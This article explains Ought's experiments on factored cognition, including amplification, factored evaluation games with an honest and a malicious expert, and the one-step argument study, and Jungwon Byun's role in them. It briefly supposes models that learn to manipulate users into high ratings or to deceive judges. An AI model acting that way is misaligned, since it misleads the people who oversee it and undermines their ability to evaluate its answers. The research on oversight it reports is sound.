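# Jungwon Byun and Ought's Experiments on Factored Cognition

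## What is factored cognition, and why did Ought test it on people?

Factored cognition is the idea that many workers, each seeing only a small piece of a hard question, can together answer it or check someone else's answer. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, tested the idea with human participants from 2018 to the end of 2019. It did so because Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had proposed a way of training AI systems that works only if the idea holds. Jungwon Byun joined Ought as chief operating officer in June 2019 and ran the operations of the experiments. Ought credited Byun and four others with the research when it published its results on judging arguments piece by piece (Ought, 2020). She later helped shift Ought's focus towards Elicit, an AI research assistant that has since become a separate company.

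### Questions without a score

Machine learning needs some measure of success. A program that plays Go, for example, learns from wins and losses. In October 2019 Ought wrote that people so far knew how to use AI only for tasks with clear metrics or fast feedback. It described its mission as making AI just as useful for questions that lack them, such as which policies would curb climate change or what career a person should pursue.

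Andreas Stuhlmüller, the cognitive scientist who founded Ought, distinguished tasks whose results are easy to measure from tasks whose results are not. A company can measure its revenue more easily than the value it creates for the world, and a seller knows more about whether a customer bought a book than about whether the book helped. In a talk in June 2019, Stuhlmüller gave the example of a person with glasses who is considering laser eye surgery. One adviser says the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another says the surgery will pay for itself over ten years. Both answers sound sensible, and the person cannot tell which is better. Waiting to see how things turn out may take years. The person asked the advisers because they know more, which also makes their reasoning difficult to check.

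Anyone training a model on such questions meets the same difficulty. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe some tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither do them nor judge well how someone else did them. Their example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Developers could train a model to imitate human opinions of the designs, which may be poor, or wait ten years for each new data point. They tend to settle for a proxy instead, such as how satisfied users say they are. This is a safety problem because a model that optimizes the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

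### Iterated amplification

Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, builds the missing training signal from easier questions. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's web page for the project, illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to work on a problem, with help from 100 equally capable and motivated assistants. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that the answers come back immediately. The person can now do much more than they could alone. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on, the third layer of assistants contains a million workers.

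Nobody can hire a million workers per question, so the proposal puts copies of a model, M, in the assistants' place. One round goes like this:

1. A human expert, H, receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of M answers the subquestion. H can ask several, one after another.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question, ideally a better one than H or M could have given alone.
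4. A new model trains on many such questions and answers until it can produce the answers directly, without the steps in between.
5. The new model replaces M, and H starts again with its help on harder questions.

*Amplification* is the name for the first three steps and *distillation* for the fourth. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, reduces the loop to one line of pseudocode. With a subscript to count the rounds, it is:

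M₍ₙ₊₁₎ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ))

M₀ answers at random, so H ignores it, and M₁ learns only what H can answer unaided. After that, the model's help becomes useful. Suppose H always asks two subquestions and distillation copies the results perfectly. M₂ then reproduces the work of H plus two copies of M₁, or three people's worth of thinking. M₃ reproduces the work of H plus two copies of M₂, or seven people's worth, and after n rounds the total is 2ⁿ − 1. Ten rounds give 1,023, even though H only asks two questions and combines two answers in each round.

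Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that training cannot in general compress an exponentially large tree of work into a single call to a model, so a perfect copy is too much to expect. They find AlphaZero somewhat encouraging, because the game-playing program learns a strong approximation to a search of chess or Go positions that no computer could complete. In their toy example, long multiplication, a person shows how to turn 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 plus 84 × 19, and to keep splitting until only single-digit products and multiplications by ten remain. A model that has learned those easy products and the splitting rule can then learn harder products by training on its own answers.

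Unlike multiplication, designing a transit system has no right answer that anyone can check. There is no outside score for a good design, so H must also supply the goal by choosing which subquestions to ask, how to weigh cost against disruption, and which risks to accept. Christiano and colleagues hope that M will learn these values along with the skill.

### The assumption, and why people could test it

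This depends on H being able to split questions usefully. Christiano and colleagues make the key assumption that a human can coordinate several copies of M to do better than one copy. They stress that the splitting need not be efficient, because even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn.

Christiano and colleagues had tried the training loop on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as it did with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the expert about how to split a problem, while ordinary training used tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm played the part of H, the expert. The experiments therefore showed that a model can learn from good splits but, as the researchers stated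 explicitly, not whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

The requirement is also harder to meet over many rounds. A ten percent improvement is enough for one round, but splitting tasks has to help in every round, or the models stop improving. Evans and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that humans can break every task into slightly easier ones. Each piece also has to make sense on its own, since a copy of M receives only the information about the larger question that H passes on. Some thinking seems hard to split this way. A student who reaches a hard problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has spent weeks absorbing concepts and tricks from the earlier chapters. A series of strangers working for fifteen minutes each would have to pass all of that along in writing.

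By July 2018 Ought was asking whether "individual agents who don't know the big picture" could together answer difficult questions. Language models were not good enough to test this on, and open-ended reasoning was well beyond them. Ought did try GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on two narrow tasks. One was answering trivia questions that take several lookups, such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools has the latest founding date. A system built on GPT-2 split the questions into parts, sent the parts to Google and got about 30% of the answers right.

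People could do it, so they took the models' place. This is a reasonable substitution for studying splitting, because a person who sees only a subquestion is in much the same position as a copy of M that does. Stuhlmüller made a similar argument about incentives. He argued that if experts are assumed only to maximise their score as best they can, designing a good way to question them is the same problem for humans and machines, so researchers can start with humans. He expected that researchers would eventually have to assume more about the experts.

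People are still only a loose match for models. They misread questions and care about things other than their score. Copies of a model have none of the politics or conflicting preferences that Christiano and colleagues see in human organisations. But people also have a lifetime of common sense, which no model had in 2019. So a failure with people would be evidence against the method but wouldn't rule it out, and a success wouldn't show whether a model could learn the same steps.

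### A frog, in two pieces

Ought's second job for GPT-2 was numerical estimation, and it supplies the smallest example of a split. The question is how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. Ought recorded the split in this form:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Number of cells in an adult frog |
| A1 | Volume of an adult frog |
| A2 | Volume of a cell in the frog |
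| Aggregation | A1 / A2 |

Ought's entry has no figures, so suppose, purely for illustration, that the frog's volume is 20 cubic millimetres and a cell's is 2,000 cubic micrometres. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so the answer is 20 billion divided by 2,000, or ten million cells. The workers who estimate A1 and A2 don't need to understand each other's piece, and either could split their own again, for instance into length, width and height.

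The example also shows how splitting a question can hide an assumption. Dividing the frog's volume by a cell's volume treats the frog as solid cells, with no room for fluid or the mineral in bone. This hardly matters for a rough estimate, but neither of the two workers could have noticed it, because only the person who chose the split saw both halves. GPT-2's predictions matched the human splitting steps 15% of the time on questions held back from training.

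Estimating the frog's cells this way is *factored generation*, in which workers answer smaller questions to produce an answer to the large one. In *factored evaluation*, workers use smaller questions to judge answers that already exist. Ought illustrated the difference with a grammar exercise. A participant in a generation experiment might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In an evaluation experiment, the participant would have to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same request. With the frog, one expert might say ten million cells and another ten billion. A judge who knows no biology would ask both experts for the volumes they used in their estimates and look for the one that is wrong.

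Evaluation also works for the eye surgery case. The person with glasses cannot judge the two recommendations directly, but if the advisers disagree about which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, the person can read the posts and see who is right. Stuhlmüller planned to reward experts for good answers to questions at that level, use those answers to judge slightly harder questions, and continue until the person could judge the decision itself. Ought had moved its experiments from generation to evaluation in March 2019, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a closely related method, in which two AI agents argue and a human picks the winner, usually after reading the whole exchange. In factored evaluation, each judge sees one step.

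### Christiano's backing and Ought's beginnings

In July 2019 Christiano wrote that Ought was "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Ought quoted him in its October update and listed him there among its new donors.

His argument started from how training works. Developers train a model to optimise a measurable objective, so at best the model behaves like an expert paid according to that objective. If so, a critical step in alignment is to find objectives that give experts a reason to reveal what they know. Factored evaluation was a large part of his best guess at how to do that, and he thought future AI systems might literally take over the roles of Ought's participants. He wanted the method to work at scale with people before models became powerful enough to join in, while there was still room for error.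 He also expected to revise the scheme substantially or reject it.

Christiano had a fallback argument that does not depend on his view of alignment. It is easier to pay someone to run a conference that gets high approval ratings than one that helps participants work out what they want. If AI has the same bias, it will get better at whatever gives quick feedback and lag on everything else. He said he was more confident that this problem is real than that the current understanding of alignment is correct.

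Christiano's support helps explain why the experiments mattered, but it is weaker as independent evidence that they would succeed, since the training proposal was his own and Ought listed him as a board member. He was also involved in Ought's early funding. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that he served as a technical adviser, gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018, and he made a separate grant alongside it. In *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy gave his enthusiasm and its trust in his judgement as one reason for its grant. It granted Ought another $1,000,000 over two years in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020.

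Byun has an economics degree from Yale and worked as a management consultant at Oliver Wyman before becoming head of growth at the online lender Upstart. According to Elicit's *Our team*, she helped Upstart's revenue and loan originations grow fivefold. She worked there from 2015 to 2019, according to *Jungwon Byun*, a profile on The Org, a site that lists company staff. Ought had been looking for a chief operating officer since at least the first half of 2018 and had relied on an interim head of operations. Byun took the post in June 2019 and became responsible for finance, legal matters, recruiting and experiment operations. Ought had switched to factored evaluation three months earlier.

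Later profiles describe her role differently. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours says in its short biography, *Jungwon Byun*, that she co-founded Ought in 2019, and Ought later listed her as "Cofounder & COO" on its team page. But Ought had already published a technical review of factored cognition in March 2018 and received the Open Philanthropy grant that May, when Open Philanthropy named only Stuhlmüller as founder.

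## What happened when people worked on questions in small pieces?

By mid-2018 Ought had built an app for splitting up questions but had not yet run an experiment with several people. The team conceded in its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) that it should have done so already. Someone who splits and answers a question alone still knows the larger question while working on a small one, so only an experiment with separate people can show how much harder the work gets when each person lacks that context.

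Ought planned for a manager to hand out the pieces to about five participants. This was harder for the manager than expected, so Ought automated the job. In the second half of 2018, it ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments, half with an app called Mosaic and half with a simpler one called Relay, according to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018).

### Mosaic and Relay

Mosaic arranges the work as a tree with the overall question at the top. A participant who opens that question can write subquestions for other people, who can split them again. The software keeps two people from working on the same piece and holds back each question until its subquestions have answers.

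In November and December 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in all but one session. Every session except the last had a time limit, generally 90 seconds for each piece.

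A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours when they split it up. Because the sessions ended after an hour, the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Stuhlmüller thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

Slowness alone doesn't make the idea unworkable, because iterated amplification only requires a group to do better than one person. But one person can already answer an SAT question, so the sessions could measure only the drawbacks of splitting up questions.

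The 90-second limit caused part of the difficulty. It forced people to split questions but also made them frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. The participants also had to agree on habits, such as whether to hand back time they couldn't use well, but had not settled on any by the end of the year.

To save time, Ought added "oracles", participants with full background knowledge and no limits. An oracle directly answers the subquestions that a group could obviously handle, so the other participants can work on the ones that might be too hard. But someone has to guess beforehand which subquestions are easy.

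Ben Goldhaber built Relay, an app in which participants worked on a problem one after another instead of in a tree. He gave them puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each participant worked for ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor, then left both to the next person. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four of them.

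Players solved four of the forty problems, but most problems got little time, so the result is not a clear failure. Attempts totaled about 47 hours, an average of 70 minutes per problem, while a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. Fifteen problems had fewer than five attempts. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and Goldhaber ran no rigorous comparison with people working in the usual way. A fuller count in July 2020 found 103 players, 48 total hours and still four solutions.

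We can learn more about splitting up work from the longest chain than from the totals. Forty-one people took turns on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers and made real progress, but one wrong line of code was still there when the last player took over. The program had grown so large that players could hardly understand it in ten minutes, let alone find the error. Participants found some remedies, such as writing tests for parts of the program and using some of their turn to tidy the notes for the next person. Relay tested the effect of short turns more than the effect of missing context, because everyone could read all the earlier work.

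Stuhlmüller hesitated to draw conclusions, but wrote in December that if he had to, he would call factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that the Mosaic participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. He also thought it likely that the experiments had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

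Ought described all of these trials as exploratory work to improve the apps, the strategies and the choice of questions, not as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Stuhlmüller later defended the small scale, saying that researchers can easily do busywork and learn nothing about the question they care about. The set-up was changing a lot from week to week, and he thought that stopping at any point to scale it up would have been a mistake.

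### From producing answers to judging them

The biggest change was the switch to factored evaluation in March 2019. Ought gave four reasons for it, some better than others.

Ought argued that if experts can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild their ability out of small pieces. Likewise, Ought wanted to be able to use an AI model trained directly to write answers, as long as people could evaluate them. The argument depends mostly on people being able to do that evaluation, which the person in the eye surgery example could not. It therefore supports studying evaluation without giving any reason to expect that evaluation will work.

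Ought also argued that checking is often easier than solving, using Sudoku as an example. A finished grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and a person who sees only one of these can check that no digit repeats in it. Twenty-seven people could check the grid this way without any of them seeing the whole, though someone would also have to check that the solver kept the printed clues. But a judge has no fixed rules like Sudoku's for deciding which sentences of an article matter, and an expert who wants to mislead the judge will choose sentences that do so.

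Ought also moved toward factored evaluation because of the size of the trees. Any interestingly complex task needed an extremely large tree of work. Oracles could shrink the tree by answering whole branches, and Ought considered letting an adversary choose which branches to expand. The adversary would win by finding a case where splitting fails. Participants would then be testing answers against someone trying to break them, which is already close to factored evaluation. Size turned out to be a weak reason for the move, because Ought's evaluation trees soon grew too large as well. But evaluation does add a second expert, whose objections can show which branch is worth following.

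Ought's remaining argument is about training and is harder to answer. Factored generation gives a model examples to copy. If the model can't copy them exactly, developers need a way to judge how good its attempts are. Suppose the example answer to the frog question is "about ten million cells". A model that writes "about ten billion cells" has changed only one letter but is wrong by a factor of a thousand, while "roughly 10⁷ cells" looks different but is right. Factored evaluation meets this need because judges choose the better of two answers, and developers can turn those choices into a reward.

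Stuhlmüller described the switch as a move from imitation learning to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. He thought competitive systems would probably need reinforcement learning. But a model rewarded for convincing judges may learn to deceive them, so Ought needed to know how judges would cope with an expert who was trying to do so.

### An honest expert and a malicious one

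Stuhlmüller said in June 2019 that the new set-up took roughly six months of trial and error. Ought could not find judges and experts separated by years of medical training, so it created a gap in knowledge by letting the experts read a text that the judge could not.

In one version the text is an album review from the music site Pitchfork, and the question is what the reviewer thinks of the album. The game has these rules:

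- The judge can read at most 650 characters, far less than the review.
- Two experts read the whole review, and each gives an answer. One is honest. The other is malicious and tries to get a wrong but plausible answer accepted.
- The judge can ask the experts up to six questions before choosing an answer.
- Each question starts a new game, in which a different judge must choose between the two experts' replies under the same rules.
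- Nobody can lie about what a quotation says or where in the text it appears.
- A game ends when its judge chooses an answer, and some judges must eventually do so without asking anything further.

Stuhlmüller's demonstration used a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The judge had to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert said it failed because of fundamental problems with the approach, and the other said it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it.

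A judge who knows nothing about pykrete can't choose between these answers, so the judge asks for the best argument. The reply is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that a pykrete boat is possible. Another judge is asked how strong this argument is. One expert says it is strong, and the other says that some claims refute it. Further questions then ask separately whether such a claim would refute the argument if it were true, and whether it is true.

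At the bottom of the tree, a judge decides whether the *MythBusters* team doubted that pykrete would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quotes a passage saying the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. Anyone can see that the second quotation answers the question. The verdict then goes back up the tree and weakens the argument for the plan.

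The two experts had different motives from the ones they would have in AI training. The malicious expert's reward depended on fooling the judge, while Ought told the honest expert to be accurate and trusted them to do so. The game could therefore test whether judges can recognise honest answers, but not whether rewards would make a self-interested expert honest. Rewards could hardly do that if judges couldn't recognise honesty.

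Six questions per game may sound modest, but the numbers multiply. If every judge uses all six, the first game leads to 6 more, those lead to 36, and so on:

| Levels below the first game | New games at that level | Games in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 36 | 43 |
| 3 | 216 | 259 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1,555 |

A tree with d levels contains (6ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / 5 games. If each game took its judge ten minutes, a full tree of four levels would take about 260 hours of judging, not counting the experts' time. Judges needn't use all their questions, and with two questions each the same four levels contain only 31 games, but a judge facing a skilled liar has good reason to ask more.

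### What Ought had learned by October 2019

By October, more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week, more than the 2018 trials had taken in total. Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote the October update, according to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. They reported that they had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably, even on reading comprehension. To show this, they needed judges to pick the honest answer consistently, however strong the malicious expert was.

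No experiment can test every possible deception, and participants may not think of the best ones. Ought tried to compensate by giving the malicious expert advantages over the honest one. This makes a success more convincing but a failure harder to interpret, since the honest expert might have won a fairer game.

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge on their own as more people tried to win. Some interesting tactics did emerge, but many worked only for this game's rules or for Pitchfork reviews, and Ought wanted methods that would generalize to open-ended questions. Its employees also found such methods hard to devise. Byun and Stuhlmüller concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to work on strategy for long stretches.

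They listed four promising ideas, none of them sufficient alone:

- Erol Can Akbaba proposed splitting each answer into separate claims and asking for evidence on each.
- Liam Donovan would have the experts state how probable it was that each answer was better, and which parts were likely to mislead.
- Christiano and William Saunders suggested asking the experts what procedure the judge should use, and then following it.
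- Saunders and Mati Roy wanted each expert to write out a complete argument at the start, so that judges could check it piece by piece.

People also made plain mistakes, such as misreading a question or the text, so the malicious expert could win without deceiving anyone. Ought's remedy was *ensembling*, giving the same piece of work to several people and letting them vote. Suppose a result depends on five judgments and each judge is right 95% of the time. All five will be right only 77% of the time. If three people make each judgment independently and the majority decides, the figure rises to 96%, for three times the work. Voting helps much less against a good deception, because an answer that fools one judge is likely to fool the others.

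Meanwhile, the trees were already too big. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on one tree for more than two months without reaching a decision on the main question. They completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions. A tree with six subquestions under each question reaches that number after two levels (6 + 36), though this one may have had a different shape. Because the tree was unfinished, it couldn't show whether the strategy led to the right answer.

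Ought responded with a variant called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. Going four levels down then takes five games instead of as many as 1,555. The method resembles AI safety via debate, in which the two sides also narrow their disagreement to one line of argument.

The saving depends on the honest expert choosing the right claim to challenge. A single path can expose a false answer that rests on one false claim, but if the answer rests on a dozen slight exaggerations, the honest expert can challenge only one of them.

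Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who summarised the update for the newsletter, saw "distinct progress" since the previous one but thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support major conclusions. He took the trouble with strategies as a sign that the people who oversee AI systems will need training in giving the right kind of feedback. He hoped the next update would include experiments powerful enough to support firmer conclusions.

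To get there, Ought planned to start smaller. Its employees would devise the strategies themselves and test them first on trees with a single layer. In the next experiment, on movie reviews, judges would see one step of an argument that someone had already written in full.

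## Could judges who saw one step each tell good arguments from bad?

Ought published the movie-review experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Judges who saw a single step of an argument could help tell some true claims from false ones, but they disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers. Ought credited William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and Stuhlmüller alongside Byun, but did not say what each person contributed.

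### An argument written in advance

In the earlier game with two experts, the argument grew as judges asked questions. This time experts finished the argument before any judge saw it.

One expert read a randomly chosen review from film critic Roger Ebert's website and wrote a main claim about it, called the root claim, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and Ought used that opinion as the correct answer. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations that might undermine each step. These rebuttals could contain only quotations, so the second expert couldn't explain what was wrong.

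Ought made three versions of each tree:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the root claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was, assuming that all the subclaims were true.

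The experts produced 51 trees about 51 reviews. Ought analyzed only the 49 trees in which every step had at least four judges. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps and steps averaged 7.5 judgments.

### Turning many opinions into one verdict

Ought decided whether a step was valid using a percentile, which reduces the judges' estimates to one number, and a threshold that this number has to exceed. Suppose four judges put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%, three quarters of the way from the lowest estimate to the next, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges.

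Ought then accepted a root claim only if every step in its tree passed. This "weakest-link" rule suits an organisation that mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims, because judges can reject a dishonest argument by finding one bad step. But the rule also rejects an honest argument if judges wrongly reject any of its steps. If each sound step passed 90% of the time, independently of the others, an argument with four sound steps would pass only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

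The problem grows quickly with depth. Ought hoped to move on to trees of depth 5. If every claim in such a tree had three subclaims, the tree would contain 121 steps. If judges approved each sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument would pass about three times in a million. For it to pass 66% of the time, judges would have to approve each sound step 99.7% of the time.

The rule can also be too lenient. If judges give each of four independent steps a 60% chance of holding, every step passes a 50% threshold, but the chance that all four hold is only 13%. Multiplying the estimates would catch this. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compares three ways to combine an automatic checker's scores for the steps in a language model's mathematical reasoning. Multiplying the scores, taking the lowest and taking the average all performed about equally well. But the choice of cut-off mattered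 more for Ought, which needed a yes or no on a single argument, than for that system, which uses the scores to guide a model among possible solutions.

### Better than guessing

At depth 0, the median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right. They couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge, so any success at the other depths had to come from the arguments.

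Ought measured success in three ways. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. For each depth, Ought searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%:

| Depth | Percentile, threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
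|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees, while those for depth 2 cover 49. Someone who rejected every claim would be right 51% of the time, so an accuracy of 69% is nine more correct verdicts out of 49 than that person would get.

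Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, which makes all three rows look better than they would on new claims. The depth-0 row gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, because its judges had no evidence and the same search through the settings still yielded only two accepted claims. The search alone is therefore unlikely to explain the ten true claims accepted at depth 2.

The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for factored cognition, because only an improvement there would show that splitting an argument helps. Judges at depth 1 see the claim and all its quotations together, so an improvement over depth 0 shows that evidence helps. At depth 2, the method accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Ought acknowledged that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Depth 2 also had an advantage, because judges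 of the top step could read up to 600 characters of subclaims and rebuttals, while depth-1 judges could read only 400 characters of quotations. Some of the extra characters, though, were template text with no new information.

### Judges who disagreed

Ought had expected that combining several judgments would smooth out occasional mistakes, but people differed widely on the same step and tended to believe what they read. The average judgment was above 50% for most steps, even those with false claims that the experts had made up.

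This explains the odd setting that worked best at depth 2. With seven or eight judges, the 1st percentile is almost exactly the lowest estimate. One judge who thought a step very unlikely could in effect veto the whole tree, and each tree had about 32 judgments. Ought had first adopted ensembling to keep one person's mistake from deciding the outcome, but at this setting a single mistake could get a true claim rejected. Ought also hadn't fixed the number of judges per step, so steps with more judges had more chances of a veto.

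Other settings gave quite different results at depth 2. Ought published the rates for three of them, from which the counts below follow:

| Percentile, threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

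Two in five accepted claims were false at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, which looks like a natural choice to make in advance. Ought found that few settings had both high precision and high accuracy.

The better evidence that judges could spot bad steps comes from the weakest step in each tree. If each step is scored by the 25th percentile of its judgments, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. Rejecting only those ten trees would give the right verdict on 32 of 49 claims (65%), but it would also accept 16 false claims, because no step in their trees scored below 25%.

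Judges who see the whole argument aren't reliable either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read complete debates on unfamiliar science and technology between two copies of an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These figures can't be used to rank the two methods because the questions differed too much from Ought's, but they suggest that the way researchers combine judges' answers affects accuracy in both.

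### False claims that looked well supported

To understand the mistakes, Ought read the trees that the method got wrong when it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the method had accepted, although the precision Ought reported for that setting implies eight. In eight of the trees, judges had failed to notice that part of a claim had no evidence behind it, and eight trees had steps that were too complex.

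One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which is fairly clear from the full review because, for example, one of them is a college graduate. But a judge who sees only the quotations may well take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers.

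Ought described the pattern with probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. Then:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The quotation alone makes the claim look likely, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. The second expert has to correct that impression with a quotation of about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would be enough, but in other cases the relevant context is spread over a review of perhaps 5,000.

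Beth Barnes and colleagues also found that ambiguity was a problem in their debate experiments. A dishonest debater might argue that there are five primes between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each part is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but adding them counts 5 twice. Barnes's team let debaters cross-examine each other, so that an opponent could ask what a word meant and hold the other side to the answer. In Ought's experiments, nobody could ask the experts whether "kids" meant teenagers.

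In another tree, the root claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. Two of its four supporting subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese Communism. The other two were that the reviewer described the film's politically charged reception and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. A judge who accepts all four might easily accept the root claim, but none of them includes the fact that the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement.

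The error is in the step from the subclaims to the root claim, so one judge had all the information needed to find it. The second expert could have explained in a sentence that the subclaims leave something out, but could not have made that point by quoting the review.

### True claims that were hard to support

With the same settings, the method rejected 12 true claims. Ought found that mistakes by the experts who wrote the trees contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. Some experts had chosen claims that were vague or not clearly true, and others had written subclaims that were too specific.

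In six cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. A paragraph in one review describes how Ruth meets an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a jerk in a pickup truck, and has a stranger in a bar spoil her new book. No single sentence reveals much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. A reviewer might also spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. An expert limited to a few short quotations has no good way to convey the overall effect.

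Ought proposed two changes that could fix some of these problems, but had tested neither. Several people could check each root claim before anyone builds a tree, and the second expert could write explanations. An explanation would probably have exposed the missing evidence about the banned film, though a dishonest expert could also write persuasive explanations.

Ought's remedy for indirect evidence was to use larger trees, which could hold more of the paragraph about Ruth. It also wanted to make each step simpler, which requires more steps. Under the weakest-link rule, every extra step gives judges another chance to reject a true claim. Larger trees can therefore help only if easier steps reduce the errors per step faster than the number of steps rises. Ought's only data on this was the small difference between depths 1 and 2.

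In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had people divide the evidence for 399 Twitter rumours among smaller subclaims. Splitting a rumour helped a language model check it only when each subclaim came with its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every subclaim did not help and often made the results worse. Ought's trees already matched quotations to subclaims. But Akhter and colleagues also found that errors spread less when a checker left doubtful subclaims undecided than when it committed to a wrong answer. Ought's rule did not allow a step to be left undecided, and with a threshold of 50%, a step at 49% failed just as completely as one at 2%.

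Some flaws would go undetected however good the judges were. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who argues falsely that a huge number has no factors, by splitting the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Both sides can know that one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and that may be practically impossible. Ought's second expert faced an easier problem, because a person who has read a one-page review can usually tell where an argument about it goes wrong.

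### Ought's own list of flaws

Ought asked readers to interpret the results cautiously and doubted that they applied to a broad set of claims. The experts who wrote the claims and built the trees were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. They were told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The claims also had to stay close to the text, so the results provide little evidence about arguments that need longer chains of inference. Experts might also be worse at defending false claims than true ones, in which case judges would be detecting clumsy arguments more than false conclusions.

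Up to eight of the 21 errors may also stem partly from mistakes in the answer key. Ought later decided that three claims labeled false that the method accepted were not necessarily false, and that the truth of five claims labeled true that it rejected was ambiguous.

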